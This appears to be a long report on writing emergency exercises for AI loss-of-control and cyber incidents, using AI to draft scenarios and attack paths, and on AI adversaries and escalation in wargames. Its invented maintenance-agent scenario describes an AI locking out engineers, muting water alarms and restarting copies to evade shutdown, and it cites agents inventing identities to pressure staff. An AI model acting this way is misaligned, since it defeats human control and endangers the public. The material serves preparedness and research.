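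AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are reportedly running scenarios of a runaway AI (Tom's Hardware, *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*). In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) finds their planning too similar to 30 years of warnings about cyber catastrophe. He objects to scripts that treat disaster as inevitable and assume the public will panic, and to news coverage that treats the existence of a scenario as evidence of the threat.

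Writers should take the criticism seriously, though it doesn't disprove the threat. If the control team announces that crowds are rioting, players will plan for riots and nobody will learn whether a clear warning could have prevented them. The control team would do better to tell players what the public has heard, then let the public's response depend on what the players say.

### Turning warning signs into decisions

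*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) lists three warning signs that researchers have identified in advanced models: deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate without help. A writer can turn each into something staff might notice. For example, an AI agent's activity report might not match the server's records, an agent might restart after somebody stopped it, or a copy might appear on a machine that nobody assigned to it.

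The same RAND report divides the response into detection, escalation and containment. Its account of the gaps at each stage suggests what to ask the players:

| Stage | Gap | Question for the players |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, and models may behave differently in tests | Who would notice first, and whom would they tell? |
| Escalation | Companies and governments have no clear threshold for an emergency response | Who can declare an emergency, and on what evidence? |
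| Containment | Ordinary security tools may not be enough, and measures may fail if the AI already controls significant resources | What can we switch off within the hour, and whose agreement do we need? |

Somani and colleagues recommend that developers set clear rules for escalation and rehearse them regularly. They also want governments to consider mandatory incident reporting and to protect employees who raise concerns. An exercise can test those protections by having the first warning come from a junior engineer whose manager has told her to say nothing.

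The writer must also decide how serious the loss of control should be. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

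A company rehearsing its own procedures could use a deviation scenario, while a national exercise usually needs a bounded one. A strict scenario leaves participants nothing to decide once it has begun, so it belongs in a discussion of prevention. At the Canadian workshop, the response Cass-Beggs and da Mota listed for rogue superintelligence was international cooperation to stop anyone from building it.

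### Writing the region's scenario

For next year's exercise, suppose all nine organisations have bought an AI maintenance agent from the same supplier. The agent's job is to keep their 40 systems running with as few interruptions as possible. The details that follow are invented.

The writer decides what staff will see the agent do before deciding why it does it. For example, the agent locks out engineers, turns off security software and mutes water-quality alarms. The writer then gives the control team a private rule that explains all three actions: the agent removes whatever has caused interruptions in the past. Engineers' changes sometimes crash systems, security scans slow them down, and alarms lead staff to stop the pumps. The control team uses the rule to decide how the agent responds to moves that nobody foresaw, while the players have to infer the rule from what the agent does. If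 the agent announced its intentions, they wouldn't have to work this out. The writer also avoids making the agent hate people, because it would then resemble a film villain.

Players may try telling the agent to stop, so the control team needs to decide in advance how it will respond. In this scenario, the agent obeys any administrator but has already locked most of them out.

**Use evidence that fits several causes.** Each early sign should make sense under at least three explanations:

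| What staff see | If criminals did it | If an update went wrong | If the agent did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers cannot log in to five systems | They are preparing to demand payment | The update damaged the password records | Engineers' changes had caused interruptions |
| Security software is off on 12 systems | They are hiding | The update conflicts with it | Its scans had slowed the systems |
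| A system that staff unplugged is back online | They persuaded a technician to reconnect it | A technician thought that the repair was complete | The agent sent a technician a routine work order |

As in RAND's exercise, the responses conflict. If an update is to blame, the organisations should give the supplier full access to repair it. If criminals broke in through the supplier, the organisations should cut off its access immediately.

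A short calculation shows how many clues the players need. Suppose they start with a 60% chance that criminals are responsible, a 30% chance that a bad update is, and a 10% chance that the agent is. They then ask the technician why he reconnected the cable, and he shows them the work order. If such an order would turn up 10% of the time when criminals were responsible, 20% with a bad update and 80% with the agent, the chances become 30%, 30% and 40%. The players now have reason to suspect the agent, but not enough to agree. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the agent's share to 78%. The writer can therefore place one clue where players will probably find it and the other where they have to look, such as in the supplier's records, and should not volunteer the answer to players who never ask.

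**Give each ability a stated route.** Stix and colleagues recommend examining where an AI system operates, what resources it can use and what it has permission to do. The same questions help a writer explain how the system became dangerous:

| What the agent does | How it gained the ability |
|---|---|
| Runs a copy on each of the 40 systems | The supplier installed the copies as part of the service |
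| Locks out engineers | The organisations let it manage accounts so that it could replace expired passwords |
| Mutes water-quality alarms | The water company let it silence duplicate alarms |
| Has unplugged systems reconnected | It can send work orders to technicians |

Every route is an ordinary permission that somebody granted for a good reason, so the agent doesn't need to escape from a laboratory or discover a software flaw. A more ambitious scenario could let the agent invent online identities to put pressure on staff. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported that AI agents did this in a UK test. An engineer from each organisation should check the table beforehand. If the water company would never let software silence an alarm, the writer needs another route or another behaviour.

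The work orders also conflict with the region's standing rule. Duty staff unplug their systems after two alarms, and the agent then asks technicians to plug them back in. The technicians now have two legitimate but contradictory instructions, and nobody has told them which takes priority.

**Human action should be able to change the ending.** Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (November 2026) covered a warning about AI agents that no off switch could stop. A writer who gives players such an adversary leaves them with nothing to try. The region's agent is hard to stop for a reason the players can discover. Its copies check on one another every ten minutes, and any copy still running restarts the others, because restarting failed software is part of the agent's job.

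Suppose one person at each organisation needs a minute to stop each copy. The power company has the most copies, nine, and the water company has six. If all nine organisations begin just after a check, they finish in nine minutes, a minute before the next check. If the water company starts five minutes late, one of its copies is still running at that check and restarts the other 39. The players can succeed, but they have to learn about the checks, find a working telephone line and agree on a starting time.

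The players should have a second way to succeed, with a different drawback. The supplier can withdraw the agent from all 40 systems at once, but needs four hours to do it. With the alarms muted, a real fault at the treatment works could go unnoticed during that time unless the water company sends somebody to test the water by hand.

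## Using AI to write scenarios, injects and attack paths

The region's scenario about a maintenance agent needs a lot of paperwork, and the work orders, login records, alarm histories and supplier letters must all agree with one another. A language model can draft these documents in minutes. It can also write injects during play that respond to what the players have just done, and help find attack paths that work on a cyber range.

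How mistakes come to light depends on what the AI is writing. Planners have weeks to find an error in a draft scenario, but an error in an inject written during play reaches the players almost at once. A faulty attack path fails to run on the cyber range. Letting AI choose the adversary's moves raises further problems.

### Drafting a scenario before play

Organisations usually use AI to write exercises to save money. *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain* (Hays and White, 2023) puts the typical price of an exercise run by an outside security firm at $30,000 to $50,000. Hays and White used a one-paragraph prompt to have ChatGPT set up and moderate an exercise about an attack on a university's passwords. They acknowledge that such a short prompt leaves out the knowledge of the organisation that months of planning would provide. The MS-ISAC guide, published by the Center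 for Internet Security, says generative AI makes scenarios faster to write and easier to customise, but it also cautions that users have to supply detailed data and prompts to get useful ones.

A workable procedure therefore begins well before the prompt:

1. The planner collects the facts: the list of systems, the dependency map, the emergency plans and the adversary specification.
2. The planner states the objectives, such as testing who may disconnect a substation.
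3. The model drafts an outline, then the timed list of events, then the individual injects. The planner corrects each stage before the model starts the next. *A guide to prompt design* (2025), written for people who run healthcare simulations, covers this technique under the name prompt chaining.
4. An engineer from each organisation checks every inject that concerns its systems.
5. The control team approves the final text and releases it.

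A real attacker could also use the facts collected in the first step to decide where to strike, so they should not go into a public chatbot. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) suggests using smaller models that an organisation can run on its own machines. These usually perform worse, but no outside company sees the data.

It also helps to keep the language model from generating or changing the facts of the exercise. In *Model-Based Authoring of SOC Simulation Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026), a structured file holds these facts, and an ordinary program turns it into alerts and a timeline. The language model writes only selected text, such as the description attached to an alert. If it writes a bad description, the time of the intrusion and the name of the machine are still right.

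A small medical study suggests that the expert check matters a great deal. In *Can a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Be Used to Create Mass Casualty Incident Simulation Scenarios?*, Navarro, Atkinson and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write ten scenarios with 62 patients in total. Each scenario took less than a minute to write and cost about four cents. Two reviewers with trauma certification gave the drafts a median score of 78.5 out of 100, compared with 94 for two published scenarios. After people revised the drafts, the median rose to 94 as well. Reviewing a scenario took a median of 25 minutes.

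Two published scenarios are too few for a firm comparison. The scale also measures how well a scenario is built for teaching, not whether it tests triage or the sharing of scarce resources, which is the point of a mass-casualty exercise. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably need less correction. But somebody would still have to supply even a very capable model with local facts, such as how long a particular hospital's water tank lasts.

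These invented lines from a draft for the regional exercise show what a check should catch:

| Line in the draft | Problem | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The AI doubles the chlorine dose at the treatment works | The specification says that it cannot operate dosing equipment with precision | The AI locks operators out of the dosing controls |
| The hospitals switch to their water tanks, which last two days | The dependency map says four hours | Four hours |
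| The regional crisis director orders all 40 systems offline | No such post exists, and the line makes the players' main decision for them | Delete |

The last mistake is the easiest to miss because the line reads well. A model asked for a complete story tends to include the response as well as the attack.

### Writing injects during play

A model could draft every inject in a full branching script for six turns, but a person would still need 91 hours to check them at three minutes each, and the players would see very few of them. It makes more sense to write each inject after the players have made the decision it follows from.

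The US Army does this in Operation Sluss-Tiller, the final exercise of its course for civil affairs soldiers, who work with civilian authorities. Joshua Corson and Paul Kuemmerlein (2026), the majors who run the exercise and the course, describe the method in *Artificial Intelligence: The New Force Multiplier in Training Exercises*. A team of two had to rewrite more than 2,000 pages to change the setting from counterinsurgency to large-scale war. Corson and Kuemmerlein recommend giving a language model all the exercise material so that controllers can ask it, for example, which meetings on day four would be cancelled after an assassination on day three.

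During play, trainees can write to people they met earlier, such as a county fire chief, and the model drafts a reply in that person's style. It also drafts social media posts in which rival factions react to the trainees' actions. Corson and Kuemmerlein treat everything the model produces as a draft, and only a person can release it. Their article is good evidence that two people can run an exercise this way, but weak evidence that trainees learn more from it, since they are advocating a method they use themselves.

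When AI writes the injects, the time needed to check them limits how many can be used. The controller has to compare each draft with the current state of the board and make sure it doesn't tell the recipient something only another table could know. Turn 5 of the regional exercise could call for 45 injects in 30 minutes. If each took 40 seconds to read and approve, a single controller would spend the whole turn checking and have no time to deal with replies. Lights on the board therefore remain useful for showing routine failures.

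Realistic drafts could be mistaken for real news if they leak. The Sluss-Tiller controllers used AI to produce articles in the name of real newspapers such as *The Washington Post*. This may do little harm in a closed military exercise, but in a regional exercise where players carry phones, a convincing report of poisoned water could get out and frighten people. Regional organisers would do better to invent a newspaper and print "exercise" across every item.

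Injects written on the spot also make groups harder to compare. *Evaluating ASCERT* examined an AI prototype that generates interactive scenarios for cyber ranges, and found that the same inputs did not reliably produce the same results. *Crisis-Bench* (2026), a test of how language models manage a company's reputation, avoids this problem by having a model pick the next event from a fixed pool of 15, because free invention might give one participant a trivial crisis and another an impossible one. Exercise organisers could approve a pool of events beforehand and let the model adapt only the wording. For the replay in turn 4, the control team should reuse the saved text from turn 3.

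*AgentBnB* (Anwar and Liu, 2025) is a more automated format. It turns Backdoors & Breaches, a card game about responding to cyberattacks, into a browser game in which one person plays alongside AI teammates and can ask an AI tutor for hints. The conversation adapts to the player, but the timing of injects depends on dice rolls. A roll of 1 or 20 on a 20-sided die triggers an inject, as do three failures in a row.

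Four graduate students tried it, with no control group. On a five-point scale, they rated their likelihood of using the AI version to prepare for a job interview at 4.25 and of using only the cards at 2.25. But they had no cards to try, and the question favoured the AI version because it described someone with only days to prepare, while the card game normally needs a group and a facilitator. All four answered all three quiz questions correctly, but nobody had tested them beforehand, so the scores can't show whether they learned anything. One student failed an attention check.

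### From a plausible description to a working range

A tabletop scenario only has to convince people, but a network designed for a cyber range also has to run. *ScenarioForge* (Acosta, Kotal and Piplai, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.6 could meet this requirement by asking it to design 50 practice networks. When the model was given only each request and the name of the file format, the range software could build four of the 50, and 35 of the files opened as empty networks. When the model was also given an example to copy and lists of permitted terms, the software could build 41.

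ScenarioForge is a framework that checks each proposed part against a catalogue of available components and repairs errors. Within it, GPT-5.6 scored 50 out of 50, as did Qwen3.8, a smaller model that anyone can download. When the researchers switched the networks on, 47 of GPT-5.6's and 46 of Qwen3.8's worked without changes.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the unaided model had no tools for testing and correcting its work, which an AI agent usually has. It is therefore better evidence for the value of checking in general than for this framework. Organisers should set aside time to start every machine on an AI-designed range before they trust the range.

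### How AEGIS finds an attack path

An attack path is harder to check than a network, because each step depends on the ones before it. Singapore's armed forces built a system called AEGIS to find such paths for CIDeX 2025, a large exercise in defending critical infrastructure. Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *AEGIS* that experts needed up to 30 person-months to write two attack paths by hand for the three-day exercise. The office part of the exercise network had 46 hosts, 30 of them staff computers and the rest servers and network equipment.

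The team first tried two existing AI agents, Cochise and OpenHands, both running Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025. Each agent had three runs, lasting between two and five and a half hours. Both mapped the network well, but only OpenHands broke in. It did so in every run but kept losing its connection and never spread to a second machine. The agents made choices that a skilled attacker would avoid, such as ruling out an attack because of a version number without trying it.

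Newer models have moved well past this point, and the best of them can usually take over AISI's simulated company network from a foothold inside. An organiser beginning today might need less of the structure that AEGIS provides. But organisers also want several paths to choose from and some assurance that the chosen one will work on the day, and the AEGIS procedure is designed to supply both:

1. **Scan with full access.** The organisers own the network, so AEGIS can log in to every machine, list its software and record which machines can reach which others.
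2. **Search for exploits.** Language models look through public sources for known flaws in that software and for published ways of using them. They also suggest weak settings and deceptive emails that an attacker might exploit.
3. **Test each exploit alone.** An AI agent tries each one from a machine in the same part of the network as the target, so that a blocked connection elsewhere can't confuse the result. The agent has to leave a file on the target, and AEGIS checks separately that the file is there, because models are unreliable judges of their own success.
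4. **Search for a path.** AEGIS combines the exploits that passed into sequences, and carries them out for real, from a machine outside the network to a goal that the organisers have set.

The last step uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores branching choices by mostly trying the branches that look best and occasionally trying others. Programs that play board games can simulate a move almost instantly, but AEGIS takes 10 to 20 minutes to run a real attack step, so it can run only 36 to 72 steps in a 12-hour night.

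AEGIS therefore starts by estimating the value of each step, multiplying the chance that it works by 0.9 and by the value of the best position it leads to. The factor of 0.9 makes longer paths slightly less attractive. If reaching the goal is worth 1, a two-step path with chances of 80% and 50% is worth 0.72 × 0.45, or 0.32. A three-step path with a 90% chance at each step is worth 0.81 × 0.81 × 0.81, or 0.53, so AEGIS would favour the longer path. If a step fails, AEGIS doesn't repeat it from the same position but may try it again from another machine. The operators often stop the search as soon as a suitable path appears.

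Tung and colleagues report that the system cut development from months to days. People still chose among the paths, acted as the employee who opens a harmful attachment, and helped the attacks avoid detection. Every AI component ran on Kimi K2, a downloadable model, so an organisation could use the system on a network with no outside connection.

### AEGIS compared with human-written attacks

Six blue teams at CIDeX 2025 each faced two human-written scenarios and one from AEGIS, without knowing which was which. There were two AEGIS scenarios, each faced by three teams. The next day, participants rated each scenario on a 12-item questionnaire with a seven-point scale. Of the 129 people who had faced an AEGIS scenario, 75 gave usable answers, giving 225 ratings in total.

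| Average rating out of 7 | Human-written | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived learning | 5.51 | 5.48 |
| Engagement | 5.40 | 5.44 |
| Believability | 5.69 | 5.66 |
| Challenge | 5.51 | 5.50 |

A small difference could mean that a study had too few participants to detect a larger one. Tung and colleagues therefore tested for equivalence, which means checking whether any real difference is probably smaller than a chosen margin, in this case half a standard deviation. All four results fell well inside that margin (p < 0.001 for each), and the widest 90% confidence interval, for perceived learning, ran from −0.27 to 0.22.

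This is good evidence that the players found the AEGIS attacks as worthwhile as the others. It is weaker evidence about training value, because the participants judged their own learning and nobody tested whether they defended better afterwards. About 42% of those eligible are missing from the results. The four ratings were so closely correlated that they probably reflect one general impression of each scenario. The organisers had picked the AEGIS attacks from a larger set, so the players never saw the poorer ones.

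The two AEGIS scenarios involved smaller attacks than the human-written ones, compromising three and four machines rather than 11 and 28. The human-written scenarios used 14 and 10 techniques that didn't rely on a published software flaw, compared with four and five in the AEGIS scenarios. AEGIS also couldn't spread to many machines at once or keep its access for later.

Tung and colleagues suggest that simpler paths may be enough for training. That is plausible for a team practising how to trace an intruder, but not for an exercise about a fast AI adversary, where the main difficulty is simultaneous attacks. An organiser could run the search several times with different goals and launch the resulting attacks together. Someone should also add failed attempts and stray scans, because AEGIS plans with information no outside attacker has. Its path therefore goes more directly to the target than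 a real intruder would and gives defenders fewer early warnings.

### Whether AI widens the range of scenarios

CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that designers can now easily write a series of scenarios instead of one. If a game always opens with China fully mobilised and American forces out of position, China always wins, and players draw false lessons. Using several openings would show which conclusions hold when the starting conditions change. This is useful, but the openings still combine factors that the designer already had in mind.

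The opposing worry is that AI only recombines recorded incidents, and many current users ask it to do that. The ASCERT evaluators gave their model source material on three famous cyberattacks and judged how well it reproduced them. Navarro and colleagues told GPT-4 to follow the most common American mass-casualty incidents, and the results included a road crash, a building fire and a mass shooting. ASIS International (2025) advises people who build simulations with a chatbot to draw challenges from resources such as CISA's ready-made exercise packages. The instructions in these cases call for familiar material, so these examples don't show what a model would write if asked for something else.

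Technical checks have the same effect. AEGIS searches for published flaws, and ScenarioForge builds only from its catalogue. That catalogue has 242 vulnerable components that match a publicly listed flaw, and 97 of them match one on the US government's list of flaws that attackers have already used. Some of this is unavoidable because a range needs parts that work. The planner of a tabletop exercise doesn't need working parts and can check strange ideas against the adversary specification instead.

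AI-written exercises should in fairness be compared with human-written ones, which are often repetitive too. *A Survey of Cyber Range Training Exercise Scenario Description, Generation, and Execution* (Garg, Boualouache and colleagues) reviews 107 publications and describes many range exercises as static, with limited use of current threat information. The technique counts from CIDeX favour the human authors, but the counts cover only four scenarios and reflect what AEGIS was built to look for.

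A planner can measure variety by entering each AI draft in the coverage table and calculating the effective number of entries in a column, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. In the region's six exercises, including the current draft, the attacker wanted payment four times, disruption once and revenge once. The squared shares add up to 0.5, so the region has effectively rehearsed two goals. Suppose a model then writes 20 scenarios, of which 14 are about payment, four about disruption and two about revenge. Their effective number is 1.9, so they add no variety of goals.

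The remedy is to decide how the drafts will differ before the model writes them. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) needed sets of 30 scenarios for testing AI models. It instructed the writing model that no two scenarios in a set could share both the main character's occupation and cultural background, and two other models then screened out duplicates. An exercise planner can similarly roll dice to assign each draft a different combination of entries from the columns of the coverage table.

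Asking for mechanisms before stories also helps, because a model can hide a familiar attack under new names and places. For the region, the request might read:

> Our plans assume that monitoring software shows which systems an intruder controls. Using the attached dependency map and adversary specification, list 20 ways this could be false, in one sentence each. No two may use the same method. Leave out ransom demands, fraudulent emails and anything in the attached list of past exercises. For each, name the plan that would fail and the line of the specification that allows the method. Do not write a story yet.

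A second model can sort a long list of scenarios. It should preferably come from a different company, because models tend to favour their own output. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) used another company's model for this reason to rate 8,356 AI-written scenarios about risks at work. It also had 45 workers each rate ten scenarios from their own occupation. The workers' ratings for usefulness averaged 3.70 out of 5, and the model's averaged 3.38 across the full set. Similar averages don't show that the model and the workers liked the same scenarios, so people should make the final choice.

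The second model should reject only ideas that duplicate another or break a named line of the specification. The screening models in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* removed scenarios with implausible details. That is sensible for ordinary test material, but in an exercise about unprecedented threats it would bring back the drift toward familiar ones. If the region has a red cell, its members should write their memos before they see the AI's list, so that the planner gets two independent sets of ideas.

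## Using AI to play the adversary

When a language model only writes injects, people still decide what the adversary does. A model can also make those decisions, using what the players have done to choose the next move. Organisers then need fewer experts to spend a day impersonating a foreign government or a criminal gang, and they get free play without a branching script. However, the control team did not choose the opponent's tendencies, and often nobody has checked them.

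### Setting up a model as the red team

Most of the set-up is a prompt that the model receives before each move. For the regional exercise it might have these parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Role | An AI agent that a criminal group has released into the region's networks |
| Objective | Hold 25 systems at once, then demand a single payment |
| Reference material | The adversary specification, and as much of the network map as an intruder could have drawn |
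| Permitted moves | Attack one named system by one named route, wait, or send the ransom demand |
| Memory | Every earlier attempt and its result, but none of the players' conversations |
| Reasons | One sentence, written before the move, naming the line of the specification that allows it |
| Review | A controller checks each move and releases it |

An adversary that represents a state needs more reference material. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an analyst supplies a model with doctrine, historical cases and findings from earlier wargames to explore American nuclear strategy, without trying to predict events.

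Organisers need to design the model's memory because it keeps nothing between requests unless they supply it again. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had models play rival leaders in nuclear crises and showed each one its opponent's last five turns. The worst betrayals stayed in the record longer, losing about 15% of their weight each turn.

Payne's models chose from a menu of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to nuclear war. A menu makes moves easy to compare, but when models write their moves as free text, somebody has to work out how each one changes the scenario.

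Payne also made the models assess the situation and predict the opponent's next action before choosing their own. Writing the reasons first allows them to influence the choice, when they might otherwise only justify it, but reasons written before or after a choice don't prove why the model acted.

If a controller needs 40 seconds to check a move, checking 15 moves takes ten minutes of a half-hour turn. The controller should ask whether the route is open and whether the adversary could know what the move assumes. A controller who also rejects moves for being dull or odd is scripting the adversary again.

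### George Mason University's test with NATO attachés

In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University tested an AI adversary on 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchors in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. An off-the-shelf ChatGPT model, already old by then, played Russia. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes five turns covering a total of about 24 hours, but an appendix gives 24 hours for each turn.

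The prompt required the model to make one national decision per turn. It gave numerical weights to Russian institutions, with the largest for Putin's regime. It also set a penalty for escalation, calculated by averaging the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. A gamemaster checked each decision for obvious errors but did not rewrite any.

The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found much of the play credible. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way and protested to the UN Security Council. It also banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage that portrayed the boarding as aggression, and began deniable underwater operations. The attachés split between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the public argument, which is the kind of split a good human red team tries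 to cause.

The experts mainly missed volatility. They said that Russia's leaders swing between restraint and sharp, disproportionate action, whereas the model raised the pressure in measured steps and never made a nuclear threat. It also seemed to lack a clear aim. At one point it proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment, apparently for the sake of having a diplomatic move. Wolfe traces most of these faults to the prompt:

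| What the experts missed | What the prompt contained |
|---|---|
| Sudden, disproportionate moves | A penalty for escalation, and nothing about humiliation or brinkmanship |
| Putin's personal style, such as direct approaches to other leaders | A large weight for the regime, but no profile of how Putin decides |
| A clear aim | No stated objective for the game |
| Aggressive covert operations | Weights for two intelligence services, but none for military intelligence |
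| The reasons for choosing one move over another | A request for a short rationale, but not for the alternatives considered |
| Delays, corruption and bad information | Nothing, because the designers assumed that the model would supply them |

The model made other mistakes by itself. It offered Poland favourable terms for Russian liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't export to Poland. It also based a "safety zone" on a maritime treaty that doesn't provide for such zones, as the Latvian attaché pointed out during play. The gamemaster had done only a light check and missed both errors.

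The weights were meant to make the model respond to events. If NATO used force, for example, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1. An invented example shows why such a small change may have no effect. Suppose the adversary multiplies each institution's support for a move, out of ten, by that institution's weight, and picks the move with the higher total:

| Institution | Weight | Support for a blockade | Support for a protest |
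|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.4 | 5 | 7 |
| Defence ministry | 0.3 | 9 | 5 |
| Foreign ministry | 0.3 | 3 | 8 |

The protest scores higher, at 6.7 to 5.6. Each extra 0.1 of weight for the defence ministry narrows the gap by 0.4, so NATO would have to use force three times before the adversary changed course, and a five-turn game might end first. Wolfe recommends larger shifts that a single event can trigger, such as a much greater appetite for risk after a humiliation. A language model may also follow the weights only loosely, without calculating the totals. A designer who needs the weights to determine the adversary's choice should calculate the totals in a spreadsheet and give the model the result.

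The feedback was inconsistent about whether the model responded to the players. Wolfe reports that it shifted its pressure as NATO acted, but also that participants thought the pressure rose whatever they did. The organisers could test this by making the model replay one turn with NATO's decision reversed.

The test is good evidence that a cheap set-up can give 15 officers plausible problems to argue about, but weak evidence about how Russia would behave. The institute describes a single game with no human red team for comparison, and Wolfe reports comments instead of scores. A newer model would probably make fewer factual errors, but its play could still seem aimless if nobody gave it an objective.

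### Red Kraken against members of Congress

CSIS's Red Kraken, the agent that played China against members of Congress on 21 July 2026, had a much narrower set of moves. Each side divided its tokens among ten attack surfaces. Five were traditional: ports, maritime awareness, freight rail, airports and roads. The other five were credentials, misinformation, sensors, logistics optimisation and prompt injection (text that tricks an AI system into obeying an attacker). A side won a surface if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

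In the first move, the American team spread its defences, and Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days. The Americans then protected the main transport hubs. Red Kraken attacked the ports again, as well as logistics software and the IT services that connect shippers, terminals and government customers. In the third move, it shifted to undefended AI logistics software, corrupting data that companies use to forecast demand and route cargo.

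An example shows how the token rule produces such a shift. Suppose each side has 20 tokens and the attacker sees the defence before moving. To win a surface, the attacker must place three more tokens there than the defenders did.

| American allocation | Cost of winning the ports | Cost of the cheapest surface | Most surfaces the attacker can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four on each traditional surface, none on the other five | 7 | 3 | 5 |
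| Two on each of the ten | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Six on the ports, one or two on each of the others | 9 | 4 | 4 |

If the defenders guard only traditional infrastructure, the attacker can take all five other surfaces with 15 tokens. Spreading the defenders' tokens evenly reduces the loss to four surfaces. The last allocation also loses four, but the attacker needs many more tokens to take the ports, so it is the best of the three for defenders who care most about the ports.

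A spreadsheet set to always buy the cheapest surface would also have moved toward undefended software, even with no data about China. CSIS points out that Red Kraken's attacks resembled those of Volt Typhoon and Silk Typhoon, two Chinese hacking groups. But the agent's training material included past Chinese operations, so its moves might resemble them even if Beijing had different plans for 2027.

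One game without a comparison can't show how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing, though CSIS concludes that the game did. CSIS does not report giving the same position to a China specialist, to the same model without the Chinese material, or to an agent trained on another country's operations. If the model would have made the same three moves without the Chinese material, the material added nothing.

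Outsiders have little evidence to check the claim against. DiMolfetta reports that journalists had to leave before play began, and CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026) had announced that the game would be private. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), the agent learned from public information. It therefore had no information about operations that investigators had kept secret or never discovered. CSIS also has an interest in the result, since it urges Congress to fund such games and work with think tanks like itself.

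The exercise could still have taught the members something useful. CSIS observes that each defensive choice revealed the members' priorities and let the attacker move toward whatever they had left exposed. Any adaptive attacker can exploit a defender's choices this way, whether or not it behaves like China.

### Whether AI players escalate too readily

An AI that plays a state badly could teach players to expect a war that the state's real leaders would avoid. Early experiments gave some reason to worry. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) describes a wargame in which all five models tested escalated unpredictably, sometimes to the point of using nuclear weapons. The most erratic model was the only one not trained with human feedback.

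*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three OpenAI models with 214 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 ten and GPT-4o nine. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. These models are long out of date, but the result is a reason to test whether telling an AI playing Russia that its leader is impulsive makes its moves more volatile.

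In Payne's 2026 study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, and 95% of them included the use of tactical nuclear weapons. (The announcement from King's College London, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the same percentage for nuclear threats. In the paper, both sides made such threats in 95% of games.) No model ever chose any of the eight actions on the menu that conceded something to the opponent. Deadlines had a large effect. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost all four against other models, but it escalated sharply in games with a deadline and won six of eight.

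The rules probably explain part of this. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game, so a concession usually brought defeat closer. In one scenario, the models were told that success required decisive nuclear action before the opponent finished preparing. People might also have escalated under these rules, but Payne had no human players for comparison.

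*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a different result. In its game, AI players ran Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with a long-standing border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they found ways out of the crisis, even after Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. League and Dawson then gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

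They suggest that escalation may come from a game's objectives rather than the model's disposition. But they ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote moves freely while Payne's chose from a menu. They acknowledge that they don't know which difference mattered. They propose running one model in one scenario a few hundred times, varying both the objective and whether players write their moves or choose from a menu.

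Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, instead blame models' training text, which contains much more about threats and resolve than about backing down. Both explanations could be right, because training could create a tendency that appears only under some objectives.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected a much larger set of answers by putting 151 scenarios to eight models. In the 76 crisis scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and to threaten their use in 8 to 22%. The gap between these results and Payne's 95% is smaller than it looks, because the benchmark asked single questions, while Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players deciding in each. If each of those 32 decisions carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 48% of games would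 include it. Longer play could explain part of the difference, and the rules, deadlines and objectives could explain much of the rest.

Jensen and colleagues also varied which country the model advised. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. The gap might reflect real differences in doctrine or a stereotype, and the benchmark can't show which. The models do use some information about the state they advise. In a small sample of answers for China, a quarter mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

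*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students in American graduate programmes. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54% of the time in the first round and 16 to 33% in the second. The second-round agreement was little better than chance, since each choice had three to six options and random guessing would have matched the students about 17 to 33% of the time.

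The method may partly explain the fall. The students discussed the results of the first round before making their next choices, but the models made their choices for both rounds in response to a single prompt. The students were also not experts, so a model that disagreed with them was not necessarily wrong. The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, with little adversarial reasoning. In this they were closer to George Mason's measured Russia than to Payne's nuclear powers.

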